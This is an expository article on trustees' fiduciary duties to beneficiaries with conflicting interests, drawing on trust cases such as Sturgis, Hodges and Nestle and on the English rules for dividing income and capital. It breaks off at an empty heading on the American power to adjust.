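# Fiduciary duty to many beneficiaries with conflicting interests

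## What a fiduciary owes when there is more than one beneficiary

A fiduciary is a person or body that has power over another's affairs and must use it for the other's benefit or for a set purpose. Company directors, lawyers, agents and guardians are fiduciaries, and some theorists add the state. The law is most developed for trustees. In a trust, one person (the settlor) transfers property to another (the trustee), who must manage it on the settlor's terms for the people the settlor has named (the beneficiaries). Most trusts have several beneficiaries, and what is good for one is often bad for another.

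Suppose a mother leaves £1 million on trust, with the income going to her husband for life and the capital to her children after his death. Lawyers call the husband the life tenant, or income beneficiary, and the children the remaindermen. By tradition interest, dividends and rent count as income, while a rise in the price of an asset belongs to capital, so the trustee's choice of investments also determines how much the husband and the children each get. If the husband lives twenty years, two respectable portfolios can give very different results. Bonds that pay 5 per cent and never grow would give him £50,000 a year, or £1 million in total. The children would then get £1 million, which would buy about two-thirds of what it buys today if prices rose 2 per cent a year. Shares that pay a 2 per cent dividend and grow by 4 per cent a year would give the husband £20,000 in the first year and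 about £596,000 in total, and the children would inherit about £2.19 million.

The family in *Matter of Will of Kline*, decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 2024, was in a similar position. Helyn Kline's trusts paid income to her daughter, whose three sons would receive the capital. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the trustee had invested for growth, and by 2021 the income was only about 2 per cent of the capital. He told the court that switching to investments that paid more income would probably have lowered long-term returns, at the sons' expense.

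Beneficiaries' interests can also conflict over risk. Schwarcz (2010), in *Fiduciaries with Conflicting Obligations*, imagines a widow with a life interest, children who receive the fund when she dies, and a venture with a 90 per cent chance of doubling the fund and a 10 per cent chance of losing it. On £1 million the expected result is £1.8 million, so the children might well want the trustee to invest. But a widow with no other money could be left with nothing, and Schwarcz thinks the trustee would probably have to refuse. If she were rich in her own right, the trustee would have more leeway.

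### Loyalty and impartiality

If the trustee wants to buy the family house from the trust for herself, her interest conflicts with the whole family's, and the duty of loyalty governs. If she wants nothing for herself and is choosing between bonds and shares, the husband's interest conflicts with the children's, and the choice is governed by the duty of impartiality, also called the even-hand duty.

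The rules on loyalty are strict. Section 802 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute for American states, requires a trustee to administer the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. If a trustee buys trust property for her own account, a beneficiary can undo the sale without proving anything more, even if the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price. Such purchases are banned by default, but the settlor, a court or the beneficiaries may authorise them.

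A flat ban on self-dealing works because the trustee can always comply by doing nothing, for example by not buying the house. But she cannot avoid choosing between the husband and the children that way, because even leaving the portfolio as it is favours one side.

*Sturgis v. Stinson*, a Virginia case reprinted in CALI's law-school casebook chapter *Duty of Impartiality*, concerned the will of Dr William Sturgis, who left his widow all the income of his estate for life, with the rest to pass to his two children. About three-quarters of the fund was a farm worth $1.5 million, which never yielded her more than $1,265.99 in a year, less than a tenth of one per cent. A 4 per cent return would have been $60,000. The executor, who was acting as trustee, gained nothing by keeping the farm, so keeping it was not disloyal. The Virginia Supreme Court still found for the widow. It held that, unless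 the will provides otherwise, a trustee who holds an asset that yields far less than the going rate, and is likely to go on doing so, owes the income beneficiary a duty to sell it within a reasonable time.

Lawyers disagree about whether impartiality is part of the duty of loyalty or a separate duty. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws calls it "an important aspect of the duty of loyalty" in its official comment. A 2020 Kansas appeal decision lists loyalty, impartiality and prudence as three separate duties, and Schwarcz criticises a New York court for conflating loyalty with impartiality. Treating them separately seems better, because a trustee who has not acted out of self-interest can still fail to be impartial.

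### Why impartial does not mean equal

Section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code requires a trustee with two or more beneficiaries to act impartially in investing, managing and distributing the property, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests". State legislatures have enacted it nearly verbatim, as in the Maine Legislature's *§803. Impartiality* and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 803. Impartiality*. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts (2007) is a summary of American trust law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Its section 79 similarly requires "due regard for the diverse beneficial interests created by the terms of the trust". A comment to that section, which Schwarcz quotes, adds that the trustee must make a reasonable effort, without personal bias, to find out what priorities the terms express or imply, and then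 give effect to them.

The most important words of the section 79 formula are the last ones, which require the trustee to regard the interests that the settlor created. Those interests may be very unequal. The comment to section 803 accordingly requires equitable treatment in light of the trust's purposes and terms, and it advises a settlor who wants one beneficiary favoured to write that down. The trustee therefore starts with the document. If it ranks the husband's comfort above the children's inheritance, she follows that ranking, and favouring him is no breach. Where the document leaves a question open, she must be impartial.

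Sometimes the whole dispute is about what the document means. The remaindermen in *Sturgis* argued that the widow was entitled to enough income for her needs, and that the executor could keep the farm as long as she had that much. The majority read the will as giving her all the income, whatever she needed. Two dissenting justices answered that Dr Sturgis knew which of his assets produced income, and that he meant the farm for his children, who were from an earlier marriage. Both sides accepted the even-hand rule but disagreed about whether the will allowed it to apply.

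Trustees with very wide discretion still owe their beneficiaries some duty. In the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *David A. Hodges, Jr. & a. v. Alan Johnson & a* (2017), the founder of a property company had put its non-voting stock into two irrevocable trusts for his wife and his five children and stepchildren. The terms freed the trustees from any obligation to equalise payments, and state law allowed them to pay everything to one beneficiary. The family then fell out. Between 2010 and 2013, the trustees signed papers three times to move the property into new trusts, a step known as decanting. The first round cut out two stepchildren, the second also cut out a son, and the third cut out the wife. The trustee who signed agreed that he had never considered the financial interests of the son and stepchildren.

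The court upheld an order that voided the transfers and removed two trustees, although the trial judge had made no finding of bad faith. The majority explained that the trustees breached their duty by failing to weigh the excluded beneficiaries' interests at all, not by treating beneficiaries unequally. On that view, impartiality is largely a duty about how a trustee decides. The court did not decide whether trustees who had weighed those interests carefully could then have eliminated them, but the majority quoted two practitioners who found it hard to imagine a lawful example. One justice dissented because the trial judge had never ruled on impartiality and the parties had not briefed it.

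It is not entirely clear how far a trustee may consider a beneficiary's needs. Schwarcz treats the widow's other wealth as decisive in judging the risky venture. The CALI chapter says that the duty does not seem to take account of age, resources or vulnerability, and asks students whether it should. The cases suggest a rough rule that a trustee may consider a beneficiary's circumstances when deciding which investments are fair, but may not decide that the recipient has enough and so cut an income that the settlor gave outright.

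### Beneficiaries together, in turn, and not yet born

The husband and the children are successive beneficiaries, because one enjoys the property after the other. Two children who share a fund at the same time are concurrent beneficiaries. Successive beneficiaries mostly quarrel over investment and over what counts as income. English courts began developing fixed formulas for deciding what counts as income in 1802. Concurrent beneficiaries tend to quarrel over who gets paid. Northern Trust's article *Trustees Guiding Families* cites a 2016 Wyoming case, *Acorn v. Moncecchi*, in which a trustee lent money to a beneficiary who had defaulted before and called in the loan of another who had always paid on time. The court found that the trustee had breached the duty of impartiality.

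When a trust's terms set no priority among concurrent beneficiaries, the Restatement offers some inferences about what the settlor intended. Lorman's *Trust Administration in Illinois*, a set of course materials for lawyers, summarises them. The settlor probably meant to favour a spouse over descendants and a child over that child's own children, and to treat separate branches of the family equally. These are guesses about what settlors usually want, and the facts of the case override them.

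The CALI chapter argues that trustees often favour the remaindermen, sometimes without meaning to, partly because they risk personal liability. If the husband proves that he received too little, the trustee can pay him the shortfall out of the trust, but if the children prove that he received too much, she cannot recover the money from him and may have to repay it herself.

Many trusts also benefit people who do not exist yet. A gift to "my grandchildren" is a class gift, which identifies its takers by description and whose membership can grow. If the grandchildren are to take when the husband dies, a grandchild born ten years into the trust will normally share with the rest. The trustee owes the duty to such people from the start. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire held that the duty extends to every beneficiary, whether the interest is present or future, vested or contingent (dependent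 on an event that may never happen).

Someone has to speak for them. *Pennsylvania Company v. Gilmore*, a 1945 New Jersey case that the CALI chapter also reprints, concerned a trust that began with about $3 million. The settlor's widow, aged 87, and his daughter, aged 60, shared the income. The daughter's three adult children stood to take the capital. The settlor also had five great-grandchildren, aged between two and thirteen, who would take their parent's share if that parent died before the daughter. The trustee could sell tax-exempt bonds at a profit of roughly $231,000, which would go to capital. Reinvesting the proceeds in taxable government bonds would have cut the widow's after-tax income from the trust by an estimated 58 per cent and the daughter's by 46 per cent.

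The adults all objected to the sale. The great-grandchildren would have gained from it, but their parents could hardly argue for it after opposing it. The court therefore appointed a guardian ad litem, a person who represents someone unable to take part in a lawsuit, with a lawyer to assist. The guardian did not oppose a sale so long as the new bonds were as safe as the old ones. The judge held that the trustee had no duty to sell. It had to protect the capital for the children, but it did not have to increase it at such a heavy cost to everyone else.

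A court can appoint a representative for the unborn in the same way. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a parent may represent a child, or one beneficiary may represent another with a substantially identical interest, provided the two have no conflict of interest. In England, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 allows a court to approve changes to a trust on behalf of minors and the unborn, generally only if the change benefits them.

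### What a trustee can do about a conflict

A trustee who cannot see a fair answer may ask the court for directions. The *Gilmore* trustee did so, and the judge thought the request "amply justified" because the trustee could not safely answer the question alone. He also rejected the complaint that it should have kept its opinion to itself. A trustee may tell the court what it thinks, and in his view it would be wrong to submit to whatever some of the beneficiaries dictate. Asking the court takes time and money. In *Gilmore*, the trustee filed in May 1944 and the final briefs arrived in July 1945. Courts are also reluctant to make the choice themselves, and they ordinarily leave the trustee to exercise its discretion and review it for abuse.

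A trustee sometimes almost has to seek instructions. Northern Trust describes *Wiggins v. PNC Bank*, in which a Kentucky bank was trustee of two trusts that had the same income beneficiary but different remaindermen. Any capital paid to her had to come from one trust or the other, at the expense of that trust's remaindermen. The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that the bank could not make that decision impartially and had breached its duty by not seeking instructions.

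Getting the beneficiaries' consent is cheaper where that is possible. Adults who understand a proposal and agree to it will struggle to complain afterwards. But consent binds only those who give it, directly or through a representative, so a family agreement often goes before a judge anyway. For example, the trustees of the Frederick Henry Prince Trust, a family trust dating from 1932, wanted to end it early under a 2007 settlement. They already had the adults' agreement, but according to a decision published by the Rhode Island Judiciary, they also asked the court to make the settlement binding on minor, unborn and unascertained beneficiaries.

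A trustee may also resign or have someone else make the decision. Under section 802, a court can appoint a special fiduciary for a single transaction that might breach the duty of loyalty. It is also possible to have separate trustees for separate groups if the property can be divided. Resignation resolves a conflict that is personal to the trustee, such as the one created by the bank's two trusts in *Wiggins*. It does little for the husband and the children, because the next trustee faces the same two claims on the same £1 million. Schwarcz makes this point about trustees who hold one pool of collateral for several classes of lender. The *Hodges* trustees tried resigning temporarily. Each time, one trustee stepped down, the settlor's lawyer took his place and signed the papers, and the first trustee then returned, but this did not save the transfers.

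An agent, by contrast, acts on a principal's instructions and ordinarily must not deal with that principal on behalf of an adverse party, a rule Schwarcz cites from the Restatement (Third) of Agency. A broker selling a house for one client may not also negotiate for the buyer unless both give informed consent, and she then owes each of them good faith, disclosure and fair dealing. The rule is workable because the buyer and seller can each hire someone else. The husband and the children cannot hire someone else to manage the £1 million. The mother deliberately made one trustee responsible for their competing interests, and she did not need their consent.

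## Fixed rules for dividing income and capital, from 1802

A trustee who chooses between bonds and shares is using her judgment, and a beneficiary who does badly may suspect favouritism. During the nineteenth century the Court of Chancery, the English court that supervised trusts, replaced some of that judgment with fixed rules, which lawyers call the rules of apportionment. They set out which assets a trustee had to sell, how much income the life tenant could take in the meantime, and how to divide money that arrived late or was used to pay debts.

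### Howe v Earl of Dartmouth and the duty to sell

Some assets inherently favour one side. Suppose the mother's estate includes an annuity that pays £10,000 a year and has fifteen years to run. If her husband lives that long and takes every payment, he gets £150,000 and the children get nothing, because the annuity has expired. Lawyers call such an annuity a wasting asset. A future interest, such as the right to a sum of money when an elderly aunt dies, has the opposite effect. It pays the husband nothing while the aunt is alive, and if he dies before her, the children take the whole sum.

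In *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802), Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, dealt with a will that included annuities. According to the law reporter's summary, reprinted in *Commentary on the Rules of Conversion of Trust Funds*, a note in a Canadian law-school journal, personal property left to one person for life and then to others "is to be converted in the 3 per cents", which meant that the trustee had to sell it and buy government stock. At 4 per cent, the rate later courts settled on, the annuity in the example is worth about £111,184 when the mother dies. If the trustee sells it for that and reinvests at 4 per cent, the husband gets about £4,447 a year for life, and the children then get the £111,184.

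Lord Eldon gave few reasons. The *Commentary* traces the whole principle to one short clause of his judgment, that any advantage "ought not to accrue to the tenant for life", and complains that later judges stretched it too far. Those judges relied on presumed intention, reasoning that a testator (the maker of a will) who leaves the same property to several people in succession must want them all to enjoy the same thing, which they cannot do if the first uses it up. In *Michael v. Callil* (1945), Chief Justice Latham of the High Court of Australia explained the rule as a requirement of impartiality. Trustees had to sell wasting assets for the sake of the remaindermen, and future interests for the sake of the life tenant.

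The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, set out the conditions for this duty in a consultation paper, *Capital and Income in Trusts* (2004). The property had to be personal property, not land, and pass under a will to people in succession. It had to be part of the residue, which is what remains after debts and specific gifts. It also had to be a wasting or hazardous investment of a kind that trustees had no authority to make. Lord Eldon excluded land because he regarded every gift of land in a will as specific, and a testator who leaves someone a particular asset presumably wants that person to enjoy it as it stands.

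The condition about authority rested on the assumption that authorised investments were already fair to both sides. That was plausible in the early nineteenth century, when the list of authorised investments was very short, but became less so as the list grew. In *Re Smith*, a Canadian case reported in 1971, the trustees held shares in Imperial Oil, an authorised investment. The shares rose in value but paid little income to the life tenant, the settlor's mother. The settlor, who stood to take the capital, asked the trustees not to sell. The Ontario courts held that the trustees had breached the even-hand duty by keeping the shares, although the trust gave them an absolute discretion to do so. The consultation paper called this result right in principle but impossible to reconcile with earlier cases.

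A will could exclude the duty to sell, but anyone who wanted to escape the duty had to show that the testator intended this. A direction to give the life tenant the property's actual income was enough, and so was a power to keep the existing investments. A power to postpone the sale was harder to interpret, since a testator might want a delay for the life tenant's benefit or just to get a better price. According to the 2004 paper, any such power stopped the duty from arising, but the Law Commission's final report, *Capital and Income in Trusts* (2009), took the view that it generally did not.

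A second part of the rule in *Howe* covered the income an asset produced before it was sold, and it also applied where the will ordered the sale. The life tenant received a fixed percentage of the asset's estimated value instead of its actual income, and the trustee added any surplus to capital. Out of the annuity's first £10,000, the husband would have received £4,447, and the trustee would have invested the other £5,553. If an asset earned less than the fixed percentage, the trustee could not make up the shortfall from existing capital. The life tenant had to wait for a surplus in a later year, or for the sale.

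### Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts and money that arrives late

Selling a future interest early is often unwise, because few people want to buy the right to be paid when a stranger dies. Trustees with a power to postpone the sale would therefore wait, leaving the life tenant without income. In *Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts* (1883), Mr Justice Chitty applied a formula to compensate the life tenant once the money came in.

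The trustee asks what sum, invested on the day of the death at a fixed rate with interest compounded yearly, would have grown into the amount received. That sum is capital, and the rest is arrears of income. If the trustee receives S after t years and the rate is r, capital P satisfies P(1 + r)^t = S, so:

P = S/(1 + r)^t, and income = S − P.

Suppose the aunt dies ten years after the mother and the trustee receives £10,000. At 4 per cent, ignoring tax, (1.04)^10 is about 1.480. Dividing £10,000 by this gives capital of about £6,756, and the husband receives the remaining £3,244. If the trustee had held £6,756 in cash when the mother died and invested it at 4 per cent, the husband would have had about £270 a year. The £3,244 equals those ten payments plus interest for the delay. The trustee does not have to guess how long the aunt will live, because he applies the formula only after she has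 died.

The split depends heavily on the interest rate. At 2 per cent the husband would get about £1,797 of the £10,000, and at 8 per cent about £5,368. Trustees also had to deduct income tax from the notional interest. If the tax rate had been 20 per cent throughout, the effective interest rate would have fallen from 4 to 3.2 per cent and the husband's share to about £2,702.

The arithmetic was certain, but it was often unclear whether the rules applied. In *Michael v. Callil*, Martha Michael's main asset was the right to the income of her late husband's estate for as long as their son Wadya lived. She had bought this right after Wadya lost it in his bankruptcy. After she died in 1939, it brought her trustees about £2,570 a year. Her will allowed them to spend income on Wadya and other relatives during his life, and left the capital and any saved income to a later generation.

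The trial judge applied *Howe* and allowed the trustees to treat only 4 per cent of the asset's value at Mrs Michael's death as income each year. If a valuer had put that value at £20,000, the income would have been £800 a year. Latham preferred to apply the *Chesterfield* formula to each payment. About £99 of a £2,570 payment received one year after her death would have been income, and about £834 of the same sum received after ten years. The other five judges held that the will excluded both rules, so that the whole £2,570 was income. Justice Rich, one of the five, relied on Mrs Michael's express permission to keep her existing investments. He objected to starting from the rule and then "endeavouring to fit the will" to it.

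### Allhusen v Whittell and the testator's debts

Executors usually pay a dead person's debts some months after the death, and until then the money set aside for them earns income. If the life tenant keeps that income, he gains from property that would never have been part of his fund, and he gains more the longer the executors delay. In *Allhusen v Whittell* (1867), Vice-Chancellor Page Wood addressed this by treating each payment as partly capital and partly income. The capital part is the sum that, with the income it has earned since the death, equals the debt.

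Suppose the mother leaves £500,000 and owes £50,000, which her executors pay after one year. In that year the estate earns 4 per cent after tax, or £20,000. The executors divide £50,000 by 1.04 and charge the result, about £48,077, to capital and the other £1,923 to income. The husband therefore gets £18,077 instead of £20,000, and £451,923 of capital remains. His £18,077 is 4 per cent of that capital, so he has received exactly a year's income on the true residue.

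The calculation in *Allhusen* used the rate the estate had actually earned, not a fixed 4 per cent. Judges also treated it more flexibly. In *Re McEuen* (1913), Mr Justice Sargant accepted that executors need not make minute calculations in every case. He also refused to charge a full year's income on debts regardless of when they were paid, because that could have left a life tenant with a negative income.

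### What the formulas treated as fair

The Law Commission describes these rules as based on a presumed intention that the life tenant and the remainderman should benefit "equally". This means that neither person's gift should lose value because of the form the property happened to take when the testator died, or because of when the money came in. It cannot mean equal sums, since the *Chesterfield* formula divides £10,000 into £6,756 and £3,244. The judges accepted the will's division of income to one person and capital to another, and protected the value of each share.

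The widow's need does not affect the calculation. A widow with no other money and a widow with a fortune of her own would both receive £3,244. In Schwarcz's example of the risky venture, by contrast, the trustee's answer depended on whether the widow could afford a loss. A testator could choose to leave a poor widow more, but the trustee could not adjust the formula to help her.

This made the rules easy to police. The children could check the trustee's sums without arguing about the husband's health or savings, and a trustee who followed the formula had little opportunity to favour anyone. The court also didn't need to hold a hearing about the family's circumstances. But the rules protected the capital's value in pounds, not its purchasing power, so the children still bore any loss from inflation. Compound interest is also only one way to compare money now with money later, and using it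 is much more controversial when the people who must wait belong to future generations.

### Why the rules fell out of use

Changes in investment undermined *Howe* first. Nineteenth-century judges regarded shares as risky assets that paid the life tenant too much. By 2004 dividends had long been lower than the interest on medium-dated government stock, and investors bought shares for growth. Suppose a will orders the sale of £1 million of shares that pay a 2 per cent dividend. Until the sale, the second part of *Howe* would entitle the husband to £40,000 a year, but the shares would pay only £20,000, and he would probably have to wait for the sale to get the rest. The rule was designed to stop him taking too much, but here it would not help the children, who would already be getting the growth.

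The 4 per cent rate was also out of date. Courts had varied the rate during the nineteenth century, but the consultation paper found that every reported decision since 1920 had used 4 per cent, and that no court had considered the question since the early 1960s. It suggested that the sums at stake were too small to justify a lawsuit.

Trustees who paid a professional to do the calculations charged the cost to the fund, often for the sake of a small adjustment. Many used rough approximations instead, and most lay trustees had probably never heard of the rules. Even the consultation paper's *Chesterfield* example contains an error. In it, £30,000 arrives after three years and the life tenant correctly receives £3,330.11, but the paper gives the capital as £26,699.89 instead of £26,669.89, so the two shares add up to £30,030.

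Competent drafters therefore routinely excluded the rules. They needed separate wording for *Allhusen*, because a standard clause excluding *Howe* or *Chesterfield* did not cover it. Where the rules still applied, they usually did so by accident. This considerably weakens the case for them, since they rested on what testators presumably wanted, and well-advised testators were choosing something else. But cost may explain that choice better than any objection to the principle. Several respondents to the consultation made this point, and the Law Commission concluded that the principle was sound.

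All the respondents who discussed the equitable (judge-made) rules supported abolition, some with conditions. The barrister Edward Nugee QC defended the idea behind *Chesterfield*. He argued that trustees may be right not to sell a future interest, but that a life tenant who has gone without income for years then has a fair claim to compensation, which can be large. He would accept the rule's abolition only if trustees clearly had a power to make a similar adjustment.

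The Law Commission had proposed such a power, which would also have let trustees invest for total return, whether it came as income or capital. It dropped the proposal because the tax authorities would have treated trusts with this power less favourably. It also rejected a narrower discretion to replace the old rules, partly because "balance" and "fairness" gave trustees too little guidance, and partly because the discretion might amount to a power to change who got what. The Commission admitted that abolishing the rules without a replacement could leave some beneficiaries unfairly treated. It answered Nugee that trustees should consider balance when they invest, so that if they buy a future interest, they also buy something that pays income. This does not fully meet his objection, because trustees may have received the future interest from the testator and have little else in the fund to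 invest.

### The 2013 Act

Section 1 of the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* stops the main rules from applying to new trusts. It covers both parts of *Howe*, as well as *Chesterfield* and *Allhusen*. It does not list the rule in *Re Atkinson* (1904), which the Commission had also wanted to abolish. Under that rule, beneficiaries share the loss on a bad loan in proportion to what each is owed. If a borrower owes £10,000 of capital and £1,000 of interest and the trustee recovers £5,500, then £5,000 is capital and £500 is income.

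Section 1 also disapplies a rule in the Apportionment Act 1870, which treated income as building up from day to day. Suppose a company pays a trust £3,650 in dividends for a year, and the testator died with 100 days of that year left. Under the 1870 Act his widow would get £1,000 as income, and the other £2,650 would go to capital. In a new trust she gets the full £3,650, because she is entitled to income as it arises. The Law Commission thought this closer to what most testators would want.

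HMRC's *Legal background to trusts and estates*, part of the tax authority's internal manual, gives the starting date as 1 October 2013. For a trust made by will, the date of death decides whether the trust is new, according to the explanatory notes to the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013*. A will signed in 1995 by someone who died in 2014 therefore creates a new trust. Older trusts keep the old rules unless their terms exclude them, and the maker of a new trust can still adopt them by showing that intention in the trust's terms.

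The Act covers only England and Wales. The Scottish Parliament went further in 2024. Section 27 of its trusts legislation ends every legal rule of this kind for all trusts, regardless of when they were created.

In England and Wales, a trustee of a new trust that holds an annuity may sell it, but the old duty under *Howe* to do so no longer applies. She must still keep a fair balance between the husband and the children, and must decide for herself whether that requires selling the annuity.

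## From fixed rules to the trustee's judgment, 1886 to 2018

The standard for that decision is much older than the 2013 Act. In *Re Whiteley* (1886), Lord Justice Lindley altered the familiar test of a prudent man of business managing his own affairs. Unlike a man who invests for himself and can spend whatever comes in, a trustee invests for people who will enjoy the money later as well as for the person who takes the income now. Lindley therefore asked what a prudent man would do if he were investing "for the benefit of other people for whom he felt morally bound to provide". The Court of Appeal of England and Wales was still applying his words in *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992).

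While prices were steady, a Victorian trustee could meet Lindley's test by buying government stock. The life tenant received the interest, and the remainderman eventually received capital that bought about as much as it had at the start.

### What inflation did to income

Suppose the trustee puts the mother's £1 million into bonds that pay 5 per cent, and prices rise by 3 per cent a year. The husband receives £50,000 in the first year. The capital would have to grow by £30,000 that year to keep its purchasing power, but it does not grow. In effect, £30,000 of the husband's income comes at the children's expense. After twenty years, their £1 million buys only what about £554,000 bought at the beginning. The husband loses purchasing power too, since his twentieth payment of £50,000 buys only what about £27,700 bought at the beginning.

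Shares tilt the other way, because all the growth in their price goes to the children.

In *Nestle*, Lord Justice Staughton described how recent this problem was. British prices did not rise overall between 1921 and 1938, rose modestly during the war, and rose persistently from 1947. In the 1920s and 1930s investors thought shares risky, and shares paid more income than government stock until 1959, when that reversed. A trustee who bought shares instead of government stock therefore raised the life tenant's income in 1930 but probably cut it in 1970.

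In *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees in Trusts for Successive Beneficiaries* (1984), Scane pointed out that a trustee's power to invest looks purely administrative but is, in practice, a power to decide who gets what. A trustee who invests for high income now and accepts a loss of capital later moves wealth from one beneficiary to another, whereas someone who invests his own money this way moves it between two periods of his own life.

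Legislatures, settlors and courts had all widened trustees' investment powers in response to inflation, but in Scane's view the courts had not improved their supervision to match. The formulas from *Howe* and the cases that followed it were little help, because a trustee with wide powers was authorised to keep almost anything. Once the trustee had sold the original assets and reinvested, the courts had almost no means of dividing the return. Scane proposed that courts treat an investment as authorised only if it was also prudent, and that prudence include protecting the capital's real value as well as providing an income. The courts would have to judge the portfolio as a whole, because hardly any single investment does both.

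### The Nestle trust, 1922 to 1986

William Nestle died in April 1922. His will gave his widow, Barbara, the family house for life and a tax-free annuity of £1,500. His sons, George and John, each had a life interest in half of the rest, and the capital was to go to the sons' children. The only grandchild was John's daughter Georgina, born in 1942. The trustee was a bank that later became part of National Westminster. Barbara died in 1960 and George in 1972. George's widow, Elsie, received his trust income until she died in 1982. When John died in 1986, Georgina became entitled to all the capital.

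The fund had been worth about £50,000 in 1922, after debts and taxes. Georgina received £269,203. The cost of living had risen twentyfold, so she would have needed £1 million to match the real value of her grandfather's estate. An index of share prices had risen by 5,203 per cent, and growth at that rate would have produced £2.6 million. These comparisons are rough, because the bank had paid some capital to the life tenants and used some to top up the annuity, while the sale of the house had added about £5,000. For her own highest figure, £1.8 million, Georgina assumed that the 74 per cent of the estate held in shares in 1922 had stayed in shares and kept up with the index.

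The bank had managed the trust badly. The will allowed it to buy shares in any British company, but it believed that it could buy only shares like those it already held. In 1959 an official told John that the bank ought to ask a court for wider powers. The bank did not need them, and nobody applied to the court. The bank later assumed, wrongly, that the Trustee Investments Act 1961 defined its powers. It never took legal advice on what those powers were.

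The bank also seems to have left the portfolio almost alone for decades. Between 1922 and 1959 it made only one change of investment that events had not forced on it. The original 53 holdings included Chinese government bonds and a Cuban railway company, and Staughton suspected that several of them had become worthless. The fund that supported Barbara's annuity held shares only in banks and insurance companies.

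From 1960 the argument was about favouritism. George lived in Tanganyika and then Malta, and John moved to Cyprus in 1969. Both pressed the bank to buy certain British government securities that paid interest free of British income tax to people living abroad. The bank mostly gave way to George. It resisted John for years but sometimes gave in, so the proportion in shares shrank. The bank was aiming to hold half of the two funds in shares, but from 1961 to 1986 the proportion fluctuated between about 36 and 60 per cent and averaged just under 45 per cent. John had little contact with his daughter, and he turned out to have his own fortune, including £330,000 invested in Guernsey.

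### Why Georgina Nestle lost

Mr Justice Hoffmann dismissed her claim in 1988 and praised the bank's conscientiousness. The Court of Appeal also dismissed it, but Lord Justice Staughton declined to join in the praise, and Lord Justice Leggatt thought that no testator who knew this history would choose the bank to manage his investments.

She lost because she could not prove that a breach of trust had cost her money. The bank's mistake about the will and its failure to review the investments did not by themselves entitle her to compensation. She had to show that they had led the bank to make a decision it should not have made, or fail to make one it should have made, and that the fund was smaller as a result.

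For the years up to 1960, Georgina relied on the share index, which had risen to 6.59 times its 1922 level, while the shares in the annuity fund had risen to only 4.19 times theirs. Lord Justice Dillon did not accept the index as the measure of a prudent trustee. The evidence showed that 21 of 33 growth unit trusts had done worse than the index between 1974 and 1986. Nobody could say that all 21 were managed so incompetently that a trustee with the same results would be in breach. Experts on both sides also agreed that in the trust's early years investors had regarded bank and insurance shares as the safest. Dillon thought it would have been possible, though expensive, to prove that a wider spread of shares would have done better, but Georgina had not produced the evidence. He also would not compensate her for losing the chance of a better result, because she had given the court no way to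 value that chance.

The judges found the sale of the house in 1959 harder to decide. The bank's brokers recommended shares in Shell and in an electrical company, but the bank put £4,947 into fixed-interest stock instead, apparently because it doubted that it had the power to buy the shares. By 1986 the stock was worth only £5,444. Dillon held that a trustee who acts for a bad reason is not liable if a good reason was available. More than three-quarters of the annuity fund was already in shares, so a prudent trustee could have chosen either investment.

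The claim of favouritism after 1960 failed mainly because of tax, which meant that the policy Georgina's father and uncle had demanded for their own benefit had probably not hurt her. Between 1961 and 1972 the shares in George's half of the fund gained 78 per cent and the fixed-interest securities only 10 per cent. But the government securities that George wanted were free of estate duty if the life tenant died while living abroad. The bank calculated that more was left after his death than if his whole half had been in shares and had borne the duty. When John died, his tax-free securities were worth £123,700, and it would have taken £259,953 of taxable investments to leave Georgina the same amount.

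The tax saving was never certain. Elsie returned to England before she died, and the Revenue taxed the securities that had escaped duty on George's death. Georgina's lawyers argued on appeal that the bank should have watched Elsie's movements, but they had not pleaded the point, and Dillon refused to consider it.

Staughton's judgment suggests that Georgina's case would have been considerably stronger if her uncle and father had stayed in England. If all the life tenants had been paying British tax, he thought, the bank should have treated the 76.8 per cent of the fund that was in shares in 1959 as permanently committed to shares and let that part grow. The share index rose about eightfold between then and 1986.

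### Need, family closeness and tax

Hoffmann had said that a trustee must act "fairly" between the life tenant and the remainderman, preferring this to the traditional image of holding the scales equally. Dillon did not think it necessary to decide whether the two differed. Staughton saw no significant difference between fairness and impartiality, and gave three examples of what a trustee may take into account.

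If the life tenant is very poor and the remainderman is rich, the trustee may give some preference to income, though she need not seek the highest income available. She should first verify the facts. The bank in Nestle had no reliable information about anyone's wealth, and Dillon thought John would have rebuffed an enquiry. A trustee who adjusts for need therefore depends partly on what the beneficiaries are willing to tell her.

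Staughton's second example was the relationship between the beneficiaries. George was only Georgina's uncle, and she would have received nothing from his share if he had had a surviving child, so the bank could favour income somewhat during his life and Elsie's. Staughton's third example was tax. The bank was entitled, and in his view bound, to consider that George and John could lawfully receive some income untaxed, but this would rarely justify more than a modest preference for income over growth.

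These remarks go further than the cases in which the settlor's words alone decided what each person got. But Staughton was discussing how far a trustee may favour one beneficiary over another when investing, and did not suggest that she could withhold income from a rich life tenant.

### How hard it is to prove partiality

Unlike a beneficiary who challenges self-dealing, Georgina Nestle had to prove a loss. She was challenging decisions that the bank had begun making twenty years before she was born, and she needed expert evidence about six decades of investment markets. The trial took seven days of oral evidence and the appeal took another eight days, and the court ordered her to pay most of the bank's costs of the appeal.

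The bank in *Nestle*, like the *Hodges* trustees in New Hampshire, had failed to consider things it should have. The New Hampshire court could void a transfer, but no order could reverse 64 years of investment, so Georgina could only ask for money and had to prove how much better off she should have been.

Unfairness is easier to prove in extreme cases. It was clear without expert economic evidence that keeping Dr Sturgis's farm was unfair to his widow. Dillon said that Georgina could have proved her loss fairly easily if the bank had put the whole annuity fund into fixed-interest securities between 1922 and 1960. He and Staughton also indicated that a claimant who proves a breach should receive more than the difference between what the trustee achieved and the bare minimum that would have escaped criticism. But a trustee who holds 45 per cent in shares when 55 per cent would have been fairer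 can nearly always find a prudent reason for it, and the court may not use hindsight. A small imbalance maintained for decades can shift a great deal of money between beneficiaries, but it is probably impossible to prove in most cases.

Leggatt also noticed that when trustees try to balance the two sides, each side can always complain that it did worse than it should have. Complaints are therefore poor evidence of favouritism, although a trustee may still give in to a life tenant who complains every month.

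### The American power to adjust

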